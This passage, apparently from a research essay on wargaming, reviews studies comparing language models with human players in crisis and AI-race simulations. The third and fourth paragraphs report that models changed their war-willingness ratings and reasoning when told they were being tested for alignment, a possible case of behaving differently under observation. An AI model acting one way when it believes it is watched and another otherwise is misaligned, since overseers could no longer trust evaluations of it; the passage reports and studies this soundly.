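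Comparisons with people give some idea of the bias. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) gave 214 national security experts and teams simulated by language models the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive and more sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models behaved like people in the opening rounds and then diverged, while explaining nearly all their choices in terms of stability and cooperation.

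The test closest to AI governance is a simplified race between AI companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), each company chooses in every round between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that earns more but increases the winner's risk of losing everything. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or relabelling the answers sometimes changed their later choices, though the game was the same. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices also responded quite differently to rivals. Pham and colleagues use published human data as a reference and do not offer the models as replacements for people.

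Replacing human players with language models may not remove the problem of performing for an audience. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a war. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which reduced the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered every model's rating. The chance of success had the most influence on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the most influence for 12 of them when it was added.

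This is close to the experiment proposed above, with 6,400 judgements in each group. Chupilkin doesn't infer deception. The sentence both announces a test and names the standard, so the results may reflect demand effects more than observation. Either way, a researcher who replaced people with models to get rid of performance would have to run the same checks on the models.

The case for using AI models is stronger in roles that organisers struggle to fill. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports a game in which an AI played Russia against defence attachés from NATO countries. The attachés, and Russia specialists who had not taken part, then judged whether its behaviour fitted Russian strategic practice. This check is limited because a convincing caricature would also pass it, but the same limit applies to judging the retired Western officers who usually play Russia.

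In the attribution experiment, a model could play the same kind of live opponent for every team. This would restore some of what the single-team format loses without adding a second group of people to perform for. Because of League and Dawson's experience with Red, the organisers would have to fix the opponent's instructions before the first session and publish them with the results.
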